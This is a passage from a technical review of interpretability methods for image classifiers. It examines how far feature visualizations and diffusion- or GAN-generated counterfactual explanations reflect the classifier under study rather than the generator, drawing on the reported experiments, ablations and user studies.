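In all of these experiments the researchers judged the pictures by eye, on coarse properties such as colour scheme, blur and layout. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals badly, even for hidden neurons where an earlier method with hand-written constraints did better. Someone relying on the generator alone could miss that such a neuron responds to faces.

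The controls used CaffeNet's own architecture, and results were worse on other architectures. The generator worked well on an AlexNet trained to recognize places, but image quality fell for GoogLeNet and fell further for ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is the more accurate of the two. This may be because these networks differ more from CaffeNet, or because gradients weaken in deeper networks. Poor images therefore don't show that a network is a poor classifier. Someone comparing networks could easily assume they do, because better images did go with higher accuracy among CaffeNets at different stages of training.

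### Fixing the frequencies instead

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) write in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that, with a generative prior, it is "impossible to disentangle" what the network under study contributed from what the generator did. They present this as established, without an experiment of their own. The claim seems right for a single picture. But Nguyen and colleagues' control compares pictures from different classifiers while holding the generator fixed, and such a comparison can separate the two contributions, at least for coarse properties.

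Fel and colleagues prefer to do without a generator. Their method, MACO, uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). When they applied Olah and colleagues' method to a vision transformer, a type of large modern classifier, the images had far more fine-grained energy than photographs do. MACO prevents this by fixing all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet, $r$, and searching only over the phases $\varphi$:

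$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. The choice of phase is based on perception research, which found that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

Some prior remains in $r$. An image's squared Fourier magnitudes determine its autocorrelation, or how alike two pixels tend to be at each distance and direction. MACO therefore gives every visualization the same autocorrelation, close to that of a typical photograph. This autocorrelation contains no information about lawn mowers, so it cannot put grass under one. But if a neuron responds to a very regular fine texture or a large blank area, its ideal image has an unusual spectrum, so MACO can't produce it. Fel and colleagues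 concede that revealing spurious features may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

The crops and noise also restrict the result. In their tests on one vision transformer, removing the crops raised the class score from about 5 to 8.2, and then removing the noise raised it to 11.7. The images looked less like photographs at each step. So even without a learned model of images, the more realistic images had lower class scores.

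To test whether the images help people, Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which would activate a given class output more. Participants who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from Olah and colleagues' method. The latter group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualization. Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of their image-quality benchmark because they reasoned that a learned prior would automatically score best on realism. They also left these methods out of the human study, so it is not evidence that MACO images help people understand a classifier better than a generator's images would.

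In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found repetitive patterns and irrelevant features in MACO's images. They also fed the images back to the classifiers that had guided the search. ResNet-50 assigned only 29.4% of its MACO images to the intended class, and across five networks the figure ranged from 9.2% to 66.1%. An image can miss its intended class because the search raises that class's score without holding down the others. The random crops may explain some of the repetition. They cover a quarter of the image on average, and if every crop has to activate the neuron, filling the frame with copies of the object helps.

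These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a related network, ResNetV2. Image size could explain part of the gap, since Fel and colleagues used images of 512 by 512 pixels and Görgün and colleagues used 224 by 224, but neither group tested this.

VITAL, the alternative that Görgün and colleagues propose, adjusts an image until the activations inside the classifier have the same distribution as they do for real reference images, such as random photographs of the class, instead of maximizing activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the right class, but this follows almost directly from the method. ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the average activation of each channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different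 positions) in its last block. An image that matches those channels' distributions for real photographs of a school bus will also match their averages, so it will get roughly a school bus's scores. It is more telling that people also found VITAL's images easier to interpret. In a study with 58 participants, free descriptions of its images came closer to the true class than descriptions of other methods' images.

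The reference photographs can reintroduce the lawn. If most of them show mowers on grass, their activations include some caused by the grass, and VITAL will reproduce those activations whether or not the class output uses them. Görgün and colleagues discuss a very similar case, a neuron for a bird's beak whose reference images also contain grass. They reduce the problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so the picture depends on how good that estimate is.

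### Neurons drawn by diffusion models

Görgün and colleagues suggest using diffusion models to make visualizations photorealistic, but warn that these models could add their own artifacts. Several groups have used them anyway. The most indirect method, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), works through text. It has a language model fill in the blanks of a prompt, passes the prompt to Stable Diffusion, and uses the neuron's activation to adjust which words the language model chooses. The classifier can influence the picture only through those few words. If they include "lawn mower", Stable Diffusion will probably add grass even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

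*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), which also makes counterfactuals, gives the neuron more control over the image. It first has a vision-language model list the objects in the five training images that most activate the neuron. It then generates pictures of each object and uses the object whose pictures activate the neuron most on average as the starting prompt. Finally, it follows the neuron's gradient back through the whole denoising process to adjust the initial noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt used at each step.

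Their best evidence comes from four neurons in one classifier that all respond to some kind of water. Images generated from the word "water" alone activated two of them only weakly. After optimization, the images activated the neurons more strongly than the best training photographs did, and each neuron responded strongly to its own images but not to those made for the other three. The generator cannot explain this selectivity, because it was the same for all four. But the activations don't show which of the visible differences between the images matter. For example, two neurons' images may differ in the waves, the light and the shoreline even if only the waves affect the activation.

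Augustin and colleagues come closer to answering that by starting from a real photograph and holding the main object nearly constant while they raise or lower a neuron's activation. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising it added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a lot, although the crab itself hardly did. Something in the background clearly affects the classifier. Sand is the obvious candidate, but the method directs changes to the background by design, and the cause could also be anything else the generator varies along with the sand. They also acknowledge that their method inherits Stable Diffusion's faults. One neuron's images have the malformed hands and feet typical of that model, and a concept that Stable Diffusion can't draw could go unnoticed.

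Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the prior as part of the definition of an explanation. Instead of one best image, they want samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $a$ the activation of the feature under study and $\beta$ a weight. They prove that, of all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to $p$. Its logarithm is the familiar sum of a generator term and a classifier term. In practice a diffusion model stands in for $p$, so changing the diffusion model changes the explanation. Samples from $q$ indicate what natural images tend to look like when the feature is active. Grass belongs in that answer if mowers usually come with grass, but that doesn't make it a cause of the activation.

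In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) use a diffusion model for a different purpose, to show what a classifier retains of a particular photograph. They train an add-on that lets the diffusion model generate a new image from the activations of the classifier's last layer that still records position. If this works, the new image should produce the same activations in that layer as the original photograph.

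A matching class label is almost no evidence that a rebuilt image conveys what was in the activations, because the diffusion model can produce a match without them. For 87% of the images rebuilt from ResNet-50's activations, the classifier's top five classes included its top class for the original image. For two newer networks, the figure was 94% or 95%. In a test reported in an appendix, the diffusion model received no activations, only a prompt with the name of the class and its broader category. ResNet-50 then ranked the named class in its top five 89% of the time and first 68% of the time, while the rebuilt images matched on first choice 63% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the appendix test uses the named class as the right answer and the main test uses the classifier's original prediction.

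A comparison across networks supports the same conclusion. ResNet-50 put rebuilt images in the original's class more often when they were rebuilt from the activations of SwinV2, one of the newer networks, than when they were rebuilt from its own. Neukirch and colleagues take the good transfer between networks as a sign of robustness. It also implies that the score is not specific to the classifier whose activations the image is meant to show. A more demanding measure compares the activations themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and about 0.6 for the newer networks, so some information is preserved, but a good deal is lost or replaced.

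### Misleading images without a generator

Removing the generator does not make feature visualization reliable. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined Olah and colleagues' method, which has no learned prior. They first added a small circuit to a network to detect whether an input was a natural photograph or a synthetic visualization. A "feather" unit still worked as before on photographs, but for synthetic images the circuit substituted a different unit, so the visualization of "feather" showed a donut or the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

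Few people would sabotage their own network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified one, Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by a visualization of a class with those caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the "cat" visualization were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualizations activate the right output, but largely by a different path from photographs. That fits the same method's poor results in Fel and colleagues' human study.

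A generator might help with this fault, since more realistic images could follow the normal path more closely and be harder for a tampered circuit to detect. Geirhos and colleagues did not test that. They recommend running their comparison on any new visualization method, and using visualizations to form hypotheses, not confirm them.

The theoretical result from Geirhos and colleagues applies with or without a generator. Suppose a visualization method works perfectly and returns the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, along with both values. If we predict the activation for any other image by guessing the midpoint, we are never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because for any neural network there is another with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between. This is a worst-case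 result, and people may do better on ordinary networks, as Fel and colleagues' participants did with MACO. But even if the grass in the lawn mower picture came from the neuron and not the generator, we could not tell from the picture how far the activation falls for a mower on concrete.

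## What does the classifier contribute to a generated counterfactual?

If a classifier labels a photograph of a face "not smiling" and the edited version (the counterfactual) "smiling", the visible differences between the two pictures may not all explain the new label. Every method that uses a generator has some steps that involve the target classifier and others in which the generator works alone, and pixels can change in both. To judge what we can learn about the classifier from a visible difference, we need to know which steps could have produced it.

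### Searching latent codes

Two early methods, xGEM (2018) and REVISE (2019), search the latent space of a generator $G$ for the code $z$ that minimizes

$$\ell(f(G(z)), y') + \lambda\, d(G(z), x).$$

This is Wachter and colleagues' objective with a latent code in place of free pixels. The term $\ell$ penalizes any output other than the desired $y'$. REVISE applies the search to decisions about people, such as loans, to find changes that would lead to a different outcome.

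The classifier influences the image only through the gradient of the first term, while the generator produces every pixel. Encoding the photograph can lose detail before any edit is made, so a fair comparison is between the edited image and the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, not the photograph itself.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) compares several methods that make faces smile or stop smiling. One measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores mean more realistic images. A variant of xGEM scored 66.9, and the paper's own method, DiME, scored 3.17. The paper attributes the gap to the diffusion model's quality and to the detail that other methods lose when they compress a photograph into a short code. Both reasons concern the generator, so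 the gap is not evidence that DiME's images reveal more about the classifier.

StylEx, a GAN-based method, uses the classifier while the generator is still training. An encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and the generator learns to rebuild the photograph from that code and the classifier's output for the original. One training penalty compares the classifier's output for the rebuilt image with its output for the original. If the classifier relies on a hospital stamp, a generator that drops the stamp will change the output and incur a penalty. This makes StylEx less likely than an ordinary latent search to leave out a feature the classifier uses.

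After training, StylEx looks for individual settings inside the generator that affect the classifier. It turns each setting up and down on many images and records the average change in the class score. It keeps the setting with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose scores changed enough, and repeats the search on the rest. The explanation thus contains settings selected for their effect on the classifier, but the generator determines what each one changes in the image. If one setting both greys the hair and adds wrinkles, it will raise the score of a classifier that uses only hair, and StylEx will show the wrinkles as well.

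### DiME, step by step

DiME was the first method to use a diffusion model for counterfactual images. Jeanneret and colleagues trained the diffusion model on CelebA faces without labels, so nothing in its training marked which faces were smiling. The target classifier is a separate network that predicts whether a face is smiling or, in other experiments, young.

The method first adds noise to the photograph $x$:

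$$z_\tau = \sqrt{\alpha_\tau}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_\tau}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_\tau$ shrinks as the number of noising steps $\tau$ grows. DiME stops adding noise at step 60 of 200, when the coarse structure of the face is still present, and has not yet used the classifier.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. Without guidance, each step would draw the next image $z_{t-1}$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu(z_t)$ and variance $V_t$, both of which the diffusion model predicts. Guidance shifts the mean to

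$$\mu(z_t) - V_t \nabla L,$$

where $L$ is a loss that falls as the image approaches the goal. The classifier can influence the picture only through $\nabla L$.

This gradient is awkward to compute because the classifier was trained on clean photographs and is unreliable on noisy ones. At every step, DiME therefore denoises a copy of the current image through all the remaining steps, without guidance, and gives the resulting clean image $x_t$ to the classifier. Generating a single counterfactual this way uses the diffusion model about 1,800 times.

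The loss has three terms:

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(x_t) + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(x_t, x) + \eta\, \|z_t - x\|_1$$

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target label. The other two penalize distance from the original photograph, one in perceived appearance and the other in pixel values. Jeanneret and colleagues set $\lambda_p = 30$ and $\eta = 0.05$. They start with $\lambda_c = 8$ and try 10 and then 15 if the label doesn't flip. So even the guiding gradient comes only partly from the classifier.

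Computing the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes too much memory. DiME instead computes the gradient at the clean image, divides it by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and applies it directly to the noisy image. This skips the generator's Jacobian, which in a latent search spreads the classifier's push over correlated features, but the denoising that follows can still spread it. In the linear example with hair and wrinkles, suppose we push the noisy image only towards greyer hair and then optimally remove noise of variance 1. The result gains 0.59 units of wrinkling for each unit of grey, although the classifier ignores wrinkles.

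### What happens without guidance

Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with several altered versions on a small random set of validation images. One version, a generator-only baseline, noised and denoised each photograph without guidance. In the table, the last two columns cover only images whose label flipped. Pixel change is the average absolute difference from the original.

| Version | Labels flipped | Pixel change | Confidence in new label |
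|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.6% | 0.0492 | 0.74 |
| Gradient computed on the noisy image | 19.7% | 0.0454 | 0.70 |
| Gradient always computed on the original photograph | 70.0% | 0.0624 | 0.86 |
| Guidance stops once the label flips | 97.3% | 0.0467 | 0.65 |
| Full DiME | 97.9% | 0.0430 | 0.92 |

The 8.6% is the share of labels that flipped just because the diffusion model redrew the face. The redrawing was not guided toward a target label, so these were probably faces near the classifier's boundary, where a slight change to the mouth was enough to flip the label. A method that ignored the classifier would still have reported a successful counterfactual for about one face in twelve.

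The jump from 8.6% to 97.9% leaves little doubt that guidance causes most of the flips, but it doesn't show which network is responsible for the visible changes. Adversarial noise also flips labels, and a guided edit can contain many changes that weren't needed for the flip.

The size of the difference from the original image is a poor guide to how much the classifier contributed. Where the unguided version flipped the label, it altered the pixels slightly more than full DiME did, so noising and denoising evidently change pixels a lot by themselves. Jeanneret and colleagues also noticed that pendants and hands change shape in DiME's images, which they attribute to the method failing to reconstruct such objects exactly. A reader who took an altered pendant as a clue about smiling would be misled.

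The comparison doesn't fully isolate the classifier's contribution. The unguided version dropped the two distance terms along with the classifier's term, so its images were freer to drift. Its pixel average also comes from the small minority of faces that flipped, which may have changed more than the rest. A stricter baseline would set only $\lambda_c$ to zero and use the same random noise as the guided run. Differences between the two images would then come from the classifier's term, although the generator would still shape them.

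### Starting from the target class's name

DiME's diffusion model was trained without labels. DiG-IN, which Augustin and colleagues also used to visualize neurons, instead uses Stable Diffusion, which can draw a class from its name. Suppose the photograph shows a dog at the beach. A vision-language model writes a caption, and the method finds starting noise and prompt settings with which Stable Diffusion closely reproduces the photograph. It then replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption and generates the image again. To preserve the layout, it reuses the attention maps from the first run, which record where each word influenced the image. This often produces a cat on much the same beach before the method has used the target classifier.

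In the next stage, DiG-IN takes 20 optimization steps, adjusting the noise and the encoded prompt to raise the classifier's confidence in "cat" while penalizing changes to the background. Augustin and colleagues say they need this stage because renaming alone often produces an image that gets low confidence and differs from the original more than necessary. Renaming a Walker hound as a redbone, another dog breed, gave an image with a confidence of 0.00 in the new class, and optimization raised it to 0.99. For a cabbage turned into a cauliflower, confidence rose from 0.02 to 0.99.

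These examples show that the classifier can matter a lot, but Augustin and colleagues picked them to illustrate cases where renaming fails. To know how much DiG-IN depends on the classifier in general, we would need its generator-only baseline, which is the share of renamed images that already get the target label.

Comparing edits guided by four different classifiers gives better evidence. The images sometimes differed strongly, and since the generator was the same, the differences must come from the classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues' altered networks provided the same kind of evidence about feature visualization.

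A single edited image is harder to interpret. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, misclassifies 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as steel arch bridges. Augustin and colleagues edited some of these images until CLIP classified them as viaducts. The arches changed shape, and the researchers suggest that CLIP separates the classes by arch shape. This may be right, but the word "viaduct" was in the prompt from the start. Stable Diffusion may draw viaducts with differently shaped arches, in which case the edit would look similar even if CLIP used the stonework. Checking against real photographs of bridges could help decide between these explanations.

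DiG-IN also restricts where the edit can appear, without using the classifier. The method uses the attention maps for the class name to pick five points on the object, and a segmentation model outlines the object from those points. The penalty then applies to everything outside the outline. This keeps a beach behind a dog nearly unchanged, so the edit can hardly reveal whether the classifier recognizes dogs partly by beaches. For neurons suspected of responding to backgrounds, Augustin and colleagues reverse the restriction, so users must decide in advance whether to look at the object or its surroundings.

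DiG-IN also reports a user study against an earlier diffusion method, which corrects the classifier's gradient with a second, adversarially robust classifier. Participants preferred DiG-IN's image in 59.5% of cases and the earlier method's in 18.1%. They also judged whether the image was realistic, whether it showed meaningful features of the target class, and whether mainly the class object had changed. A skilful text-guided edit could do well on all of these without any classifier, so the study measures the quality of the edit more than its value as an explanation.

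### Filtering the gradient by agreement

LDCE, the diffusion-based method of Farid and colleagues, uses what the generator has learned about the target class through a gradient filter, which deletes the classifier's gradient wherever it points too far from the diffusion model's direction towards that class. LDCE computes the classifier's gradient on a quick estimate of the clean image, which the diffusion model makes without using the class name.

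LDCE applies the filter separately at every position of the latent code. The largest angle it allows ranges from 45° to 55°, depending on the dataset and model. Farid and colleagues chose these thresholds and other settings by hand, using 10 to 20 example images. The filter is fairly strict, because Stable Diffusion's latent code has four numbers at each position, and two random directions in four dimensions lie within 50° of each other only about 12% of the time. Still, some adversarial gradient will get through by chance.

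After filtering, the published algorithm also rescales the surviving gradient to a length that depends on the diffusion model's prediction, regardless of how much of the gradient survived. If the filter deletes the gradient over most of the image, what remains is scaled up. So the filter can't introduce a new direction at any position, but it shifts the classifier's influence towards positions where the two networks agree.

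Farid and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 as the target classifier. Without the filter, 98.4% of the edits reached the target label. With it, 83.1% did using a diffusion model that takes class labels, and 84.4% did using one that takes text. The class-label model with the filter also produced more realistic images, with an FID of 14.0, compared with 21.7 without the filter.

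The drop of about 15 percentage points could mean that the filter blocked adversarial changes, as intended, or that it deleted real evidence, like the hospital stamp. The flip rates can't distinguish these cases. Either way, the successful edits come disproportionately from images whose label can flip along a direction that the diffusion model also associates with the class. A collection of such edits would make the classifier look more like the generator than it is.

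Farid and colleagues acknowledge that social biases in the diffusion model may appear in the explanations and make them misleading. Their ablation removes the filter but keeps the classifier, so it doesn't measure what the generator would do alone.

### Using the gradient to draw a mask

Two methods from 2026 use the classifier to limit where the image can change. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps DiME's diffusion model and loss but replaces the nested denoising with a one-step estimate of the clean image, which makes it more than 30 times faster. At each step, it measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to each pixel and selects the top 5% of pixels for smiles or the top 10% for most other tasks. It widens this region slightly to form a mask, then replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph. The mask moves as the image changes, and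 a smaller mask inside it controls which changes appear in the clean image.

The mask prevents many of the changes that the generator would otherwise make without direction from the classifier. A pendant, for example, can no longer change shape unless the classifier's gradient is strong there. In an ablation on smiles, Guo and colleagues used a separate network to count how many facial attributes changed in each edit. With strong guidance, the average was 5.71 without the mask and 2.78 with it. All labels flipped in both cases, so roughly half of the changes in the unmasked edits were unnecessary for the flip. The unmasked images also had visible artifacts, which may have inflated the count. A low count isn't always better, because a classifier may depend on several linked attributes, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out in proposing a correlation score.

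The classifier contributes a location and a direction, but the generator supplies the content. If the gradient is strong at the corner of the mouth, the diffusion model draws the lips, teeth and shadows there in whatever way makes a believable face. The mask is also the same size whether the classifier uses a small mark or the whole head. Guo and colleagues note that on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet, noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place. Flip rates also vary with the dataset. DiME's guidance worked well on faces, but they cite a flip rate of 0% for it on three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, compared with at least 99.7% for MaskDiME.

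*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the classifier a larger role. It mixes the photograph with noise once, in proportions of 60 to 40, and then adjusts this noisy image up to 15 times without changing the noise level. After each adjustment, a one-step generator predicts a clean image for the classifier. The classifier's gradient determines both the direction of the next adjustment and a mask. The classifier's confidence helps set the size of the adjustment, and the process stops once confidence in the target label reaches 85%. Unlike DiME, FiRe passes the gradient back through the generator, so the generator's correlations affect the direction as well as the content.

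FiRe's ablation on smiles agrees with MaskDiME's. Adding the mask lowered the average number of changed attributes from 2.95 to 1.44 and raised the flip rate from 95.2% to 99.9%. Stopping early and adjusting the guidance strength lowered the average further, to 1.22, with the same flip rate. Most of that last reduction came from stopping early, so without it the method kept changing faces after their labels had flipped.

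FiRe's mask keeps only the largest connected region of the most sensitive pixels. The final image uses the generator's prediction inside a softened version of that region and the original photograph outside it. This could matter in an audit, because if a classifier relies on both a lesion in the middle of a scan and a hospital stamp in the corner, the edit can show only one of them.

Zeng and colleagues also used FiRe to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays, and all of the edits flipped the label. This is a favourable case for a mask, because a pacemaker is a compact object with a clear outline. The gradient can indicate where the pacemaker is but not what tissue lies behind it, so the generator must infer that tissue.

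### A classifier that acts during training

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) shifts most of the classifier's influence to the generator's training. The generator learns a flow, a rule for how every pixel should change as an image of one class gradually turns into an image of another. Once trained, it converts a photograph into an image of the target class in a single pass, without a search or further gradients from the classifier.

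Training uses the classifier in two ways. First, the classifier's predictions sort the training images into classes. For a given source and target class, the method takes a random batch from each and pairs every source image with the most similar target image, comparing their latent codes from a variational autoencoder. The network receives a blend of the two paired images and learns to predict the difference between them. Second, the method takes a small step along the predicted difference, gives the result to the classifier and penalizes low confidence in the target class. This penalty grows as the blend approaches the target image.

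The sorting step can bring back the wrinkles. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average difference between the paired images. If the classifier judges age from grey hair alone, and grey hair has a correlation of 0.8 with wrinkles, the faces it labels "old" will also be more wrinkled on average, by 0.8 units for each unit of grey. With random pairs, the flow would learn to add wrinkles in the same proportion as the latent search did. Pairing similar images should reduce this, because a good match for a smooth-skinned face with dark hair is a smooth-skinned face with grey hair. But the match has to come from one random batch, which may not contain such a face.

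CounterFlow's training objective doesn't confine the edit to any region. Instead, the pairing keeps the result close to the original, and this seems to work for simple images. In the paper's examples, handwritten digits keep their slant and stroke thickness when they turn into other digits, and small photographs of objects keep their colour and orientation.

Suppose two classifiers give every training image the same label, one based on hair and the other on wrinkles. The sorting step produces the same classes and pairs for both. Only the penalty for low confidence can make their counterfactuals differ, and if its weight is small, their explanations will be nearly the same.

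## What happens when the classifier is random or a second one guides the edit?

One way to test how much a counterfactual depends on the target classifier is to replace that classifier with an untrained network. If the edited photographs still show features of the target class, those features came from another source. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, using a method in which a second classifier helps guide the edit. Other classifiers assigned roughly a fifth of the edits made with the untrained network to the target class. The second classifier's role in the method explains this result.

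### Why an ordinary classifier changes so little

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduces DVCE, which guides a diffusion model much as DiME does, but on ImageNet and with a one-step estimate of the clean image at each step. DVCE adds noise for half of the 200 steps and then denoises. It scales the gradients of the class score and of the distance penalty to length one before weighting them, so that the same settings work for every image and classifier.

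With an ordinary classifier, this procedure hardly changes the photograph. When a Swin transformer, an accurate modern classifier, guided the edit, the predicted label changed from "ladybug" to "weevil" with a confidence of 0.99 and almost no visible difference in the image. The result is in effect an adversarial example. Denoising shrinks the adversarial part of the gradient, but enough remains to flip the label, and the distance penalty favours such small changes over visible ones.

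The gradient is also unstable. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), part of the team that ran the random-network experiment two years earlier, studied a network that labels faces as female or not. It had trained only on clean photographs, and its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising steps. Giving it one-step estimates of the clean image restored much of the accuracy, but its gradient still changed more from one step to the next than that of a classifier trained on noisy images. Steps in changing directions largely cancel, so a hundred equal steps in unrelated directions move an image about as far as ten in a single direction.

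### A cone around the gradient

A robust classifier is trained on adversarial examples, so faint patterns have little effect on its output and its gradient puts more weight on things people can see. It is also less accurate. The robust ResNet-50 used in DVCE classifies 57.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the Swin transformer. Augustin and colleagues wanted to use the robust classifier's gradient to help explain the accurate one.

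Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust classifier's. DVCE replaces $v$ with

$$P(w) = \begin{cases} w & \text{if the angle between } w \text{ and } v \text{ is at most } \alpha, \\ \langle u, w \rangle\, u & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

$$u = \cos\alpha \, \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin\alpha \, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. The directions within an angle $\alpha$ of $v$ form a cone, and $u$ is the direction on its edge closest to $w$. Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30° and rescale the result to length one, so only its direction matters.

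Suppose an edit can add two things to an image, a faint noise pattern that nobody would notice and stripes on an animal's coat. The target classifier responds only to the noise, so $v = (1, 0)$, and the robust classifier responds only to the stripes, so $w = (0, 1)$. The angle between them is 90°, and the formula gives $u = (0.87, 0.5)$. Each step of length one therefore adds half a unit of stripes, which are the only change a viewer sees but have no effect on the target classifier.

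Augustin and colleagues defend the projection on the grounds that a step inside the cone always raises the target classifier's score. This is right for small steps, at least while the two gradients are less than 120° apart (beyond that, $\langle u, w \rangle$ is negative and the step reverses). In the example, the score rises at 87% of the rate it would along $v$ itself, but the entire rise comes from the noise. The guarantee also holds for any $w$, even one from a classifier trained on a different class. So the defence shows that the edit as a whole raises the target's score, but not whether the visible part does.

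They otherwise took care to exclude outside influences. They chose a diffusion model trained without labels so that all features of the target class would come from the classifier under study, and they criticized an earlier method for using a class-conditional GAN, which might introduce a bias. The robust classifier reintroduces class information because it was also trained on ImageNet labels. They list the reliance on it as a limitation, but mainly because robust models are hard to train.

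Some evidence suggests that the target classifier still affects the edits. Edits for three ordinary classifiers differed even when the same robust classifier helped guide them, for example in the roofs and towers drawn for "church" and "stupa". A user study with 20 participants is less relevant because its target was the robust classifier itself, with the projection switched off. Participants in that study found meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's images, against 48.4% and 38.7% for two other methods.

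### A network with random weights

Väth and colleagues tested DVCE's design on seven classifiers. Six were trained on ImageNet: the robust ResNet-50, AlexNet, a U-Net trained on noisy images, ConvNeXt, a Swin transformer, and SimCLR, which learns most of its features without labels. The seventh was an AlexNet with random weights. For each classifier, they edited 50 photographs from each of six classes towards each of eleven target classes, which makes 3,300 edits. They did this with four variants of the method, which used the projection, the one-step estimate of the clean image, both, or neither. This produced 92,400 images in total.

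For each edit, they recorded whether the guiding network assigned it to the target class and whether the other classifiers did. The second measure is an inexpensive substitute for human judges. An edit that only the guiding network assigns to the target class is probably adversarial.

The table gives results for the closest pairs of classes, such as cheetah and leopard, with the one-step estimate switched on. Each figure is the share of edits assigned to the target class. The figures without the projection come from adding the published changes to the published scores.

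| Classifier judging the edits | Random network, with projection | Random network, without | ConvNeXt, with projection | ConvNeXt, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guiding network itself | 0% | 0% | 95% | 83% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 21% | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 4% | 36% | 6% |
| U-Net | 22% | 1% | 40% | 5% |
| ConvNeXt | 17% | 1% | – | – |
| Swin transformer | 14% | 0% | 54% | 20% |

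Väth and colleagues had predicted that edits for the random network would contain no meaningful changes, but with the projection they did. They conclude that the robust classifier supplied the meaningful directions, since the random network's gradient is unrelated to the target class. Switching off the one-step estimate hardly affected the random network's results, which fits this reading. For more distant pairs of classes, such as cheetah and pizza, the other classifiers accepted only 5% to 8% of the random network's edits.

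The run without the projection is close to a generator-only baseline. Its scores of 0% to 4% suggest that this unlabelled diffusion model rarely turns a cheetah into a leopard by itself, though it still changes the images a lot. On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, the random network's edits without the projection were 0.22 away from the originals, and ConvNeXt's were 0.25. As with DiME's altered pendants, most of that change evidently doesn't require a trained classifier.

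In the ConvNeXt columns, a trained target replaces the random network. With the Swin transformer as judge, this raised the share of successful edits from 14% to 54%, but with AlexNet it rose only from 23% to 36%. The smallest rise, from 21% to 28%, is the least informative because the judge was the same robust network that helped guide the edits. The target classifier therefore does affect the visible result, but the measured size of its contribution depends a good deal on which network judges the edits.

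Without the projection, ConvNeXt still accepted 83% of its own edits, while the other classifiers accepted between 1% and 20%. Väth and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that the projection separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples. But if nearly everything recognizable in the edits disappears when the second classifier is removed, the recognizable part may be weak evidence about the first.

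They recommend discarding any edit that the target classifier does not assign to the target class. This check is worth doing because it would remove all of the random network's edits, but it would remove only 5% of ConvNeXt's. The remaining edits would include any in which invisible noise flipped ConvNeXt's label while the robust classifier produced the leopard's spots.

Guidance from the robust classifier can also make edits less successful. SimCLR assigned only 45% of its edits to the target class with the projection, compared with 57% without it. Väth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's gradient and the robust classifier's often pointed in different directions, so the compromise between them was not a useful direction for the edit.

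### Nearly perpendicular gradients

While developing LDCE, Farid and colleagues measured how often the two gradients disagree. They generated DVCE edits for 100 images and recorded the angle between the target's gradient and the robust classifier's over 100 steps. In 97.73% of cases, the angle was more than 60°, twice what the cone allows. The method therefore almost always replaced the robust gradient with a direction on the cone's edge, as in the example with the stripes. They also found that edits made with the projection looked much like edits guided by the robust classifier alone. They conclude that the changes in a DVCE edit cannot be credited to the target classifier alone.

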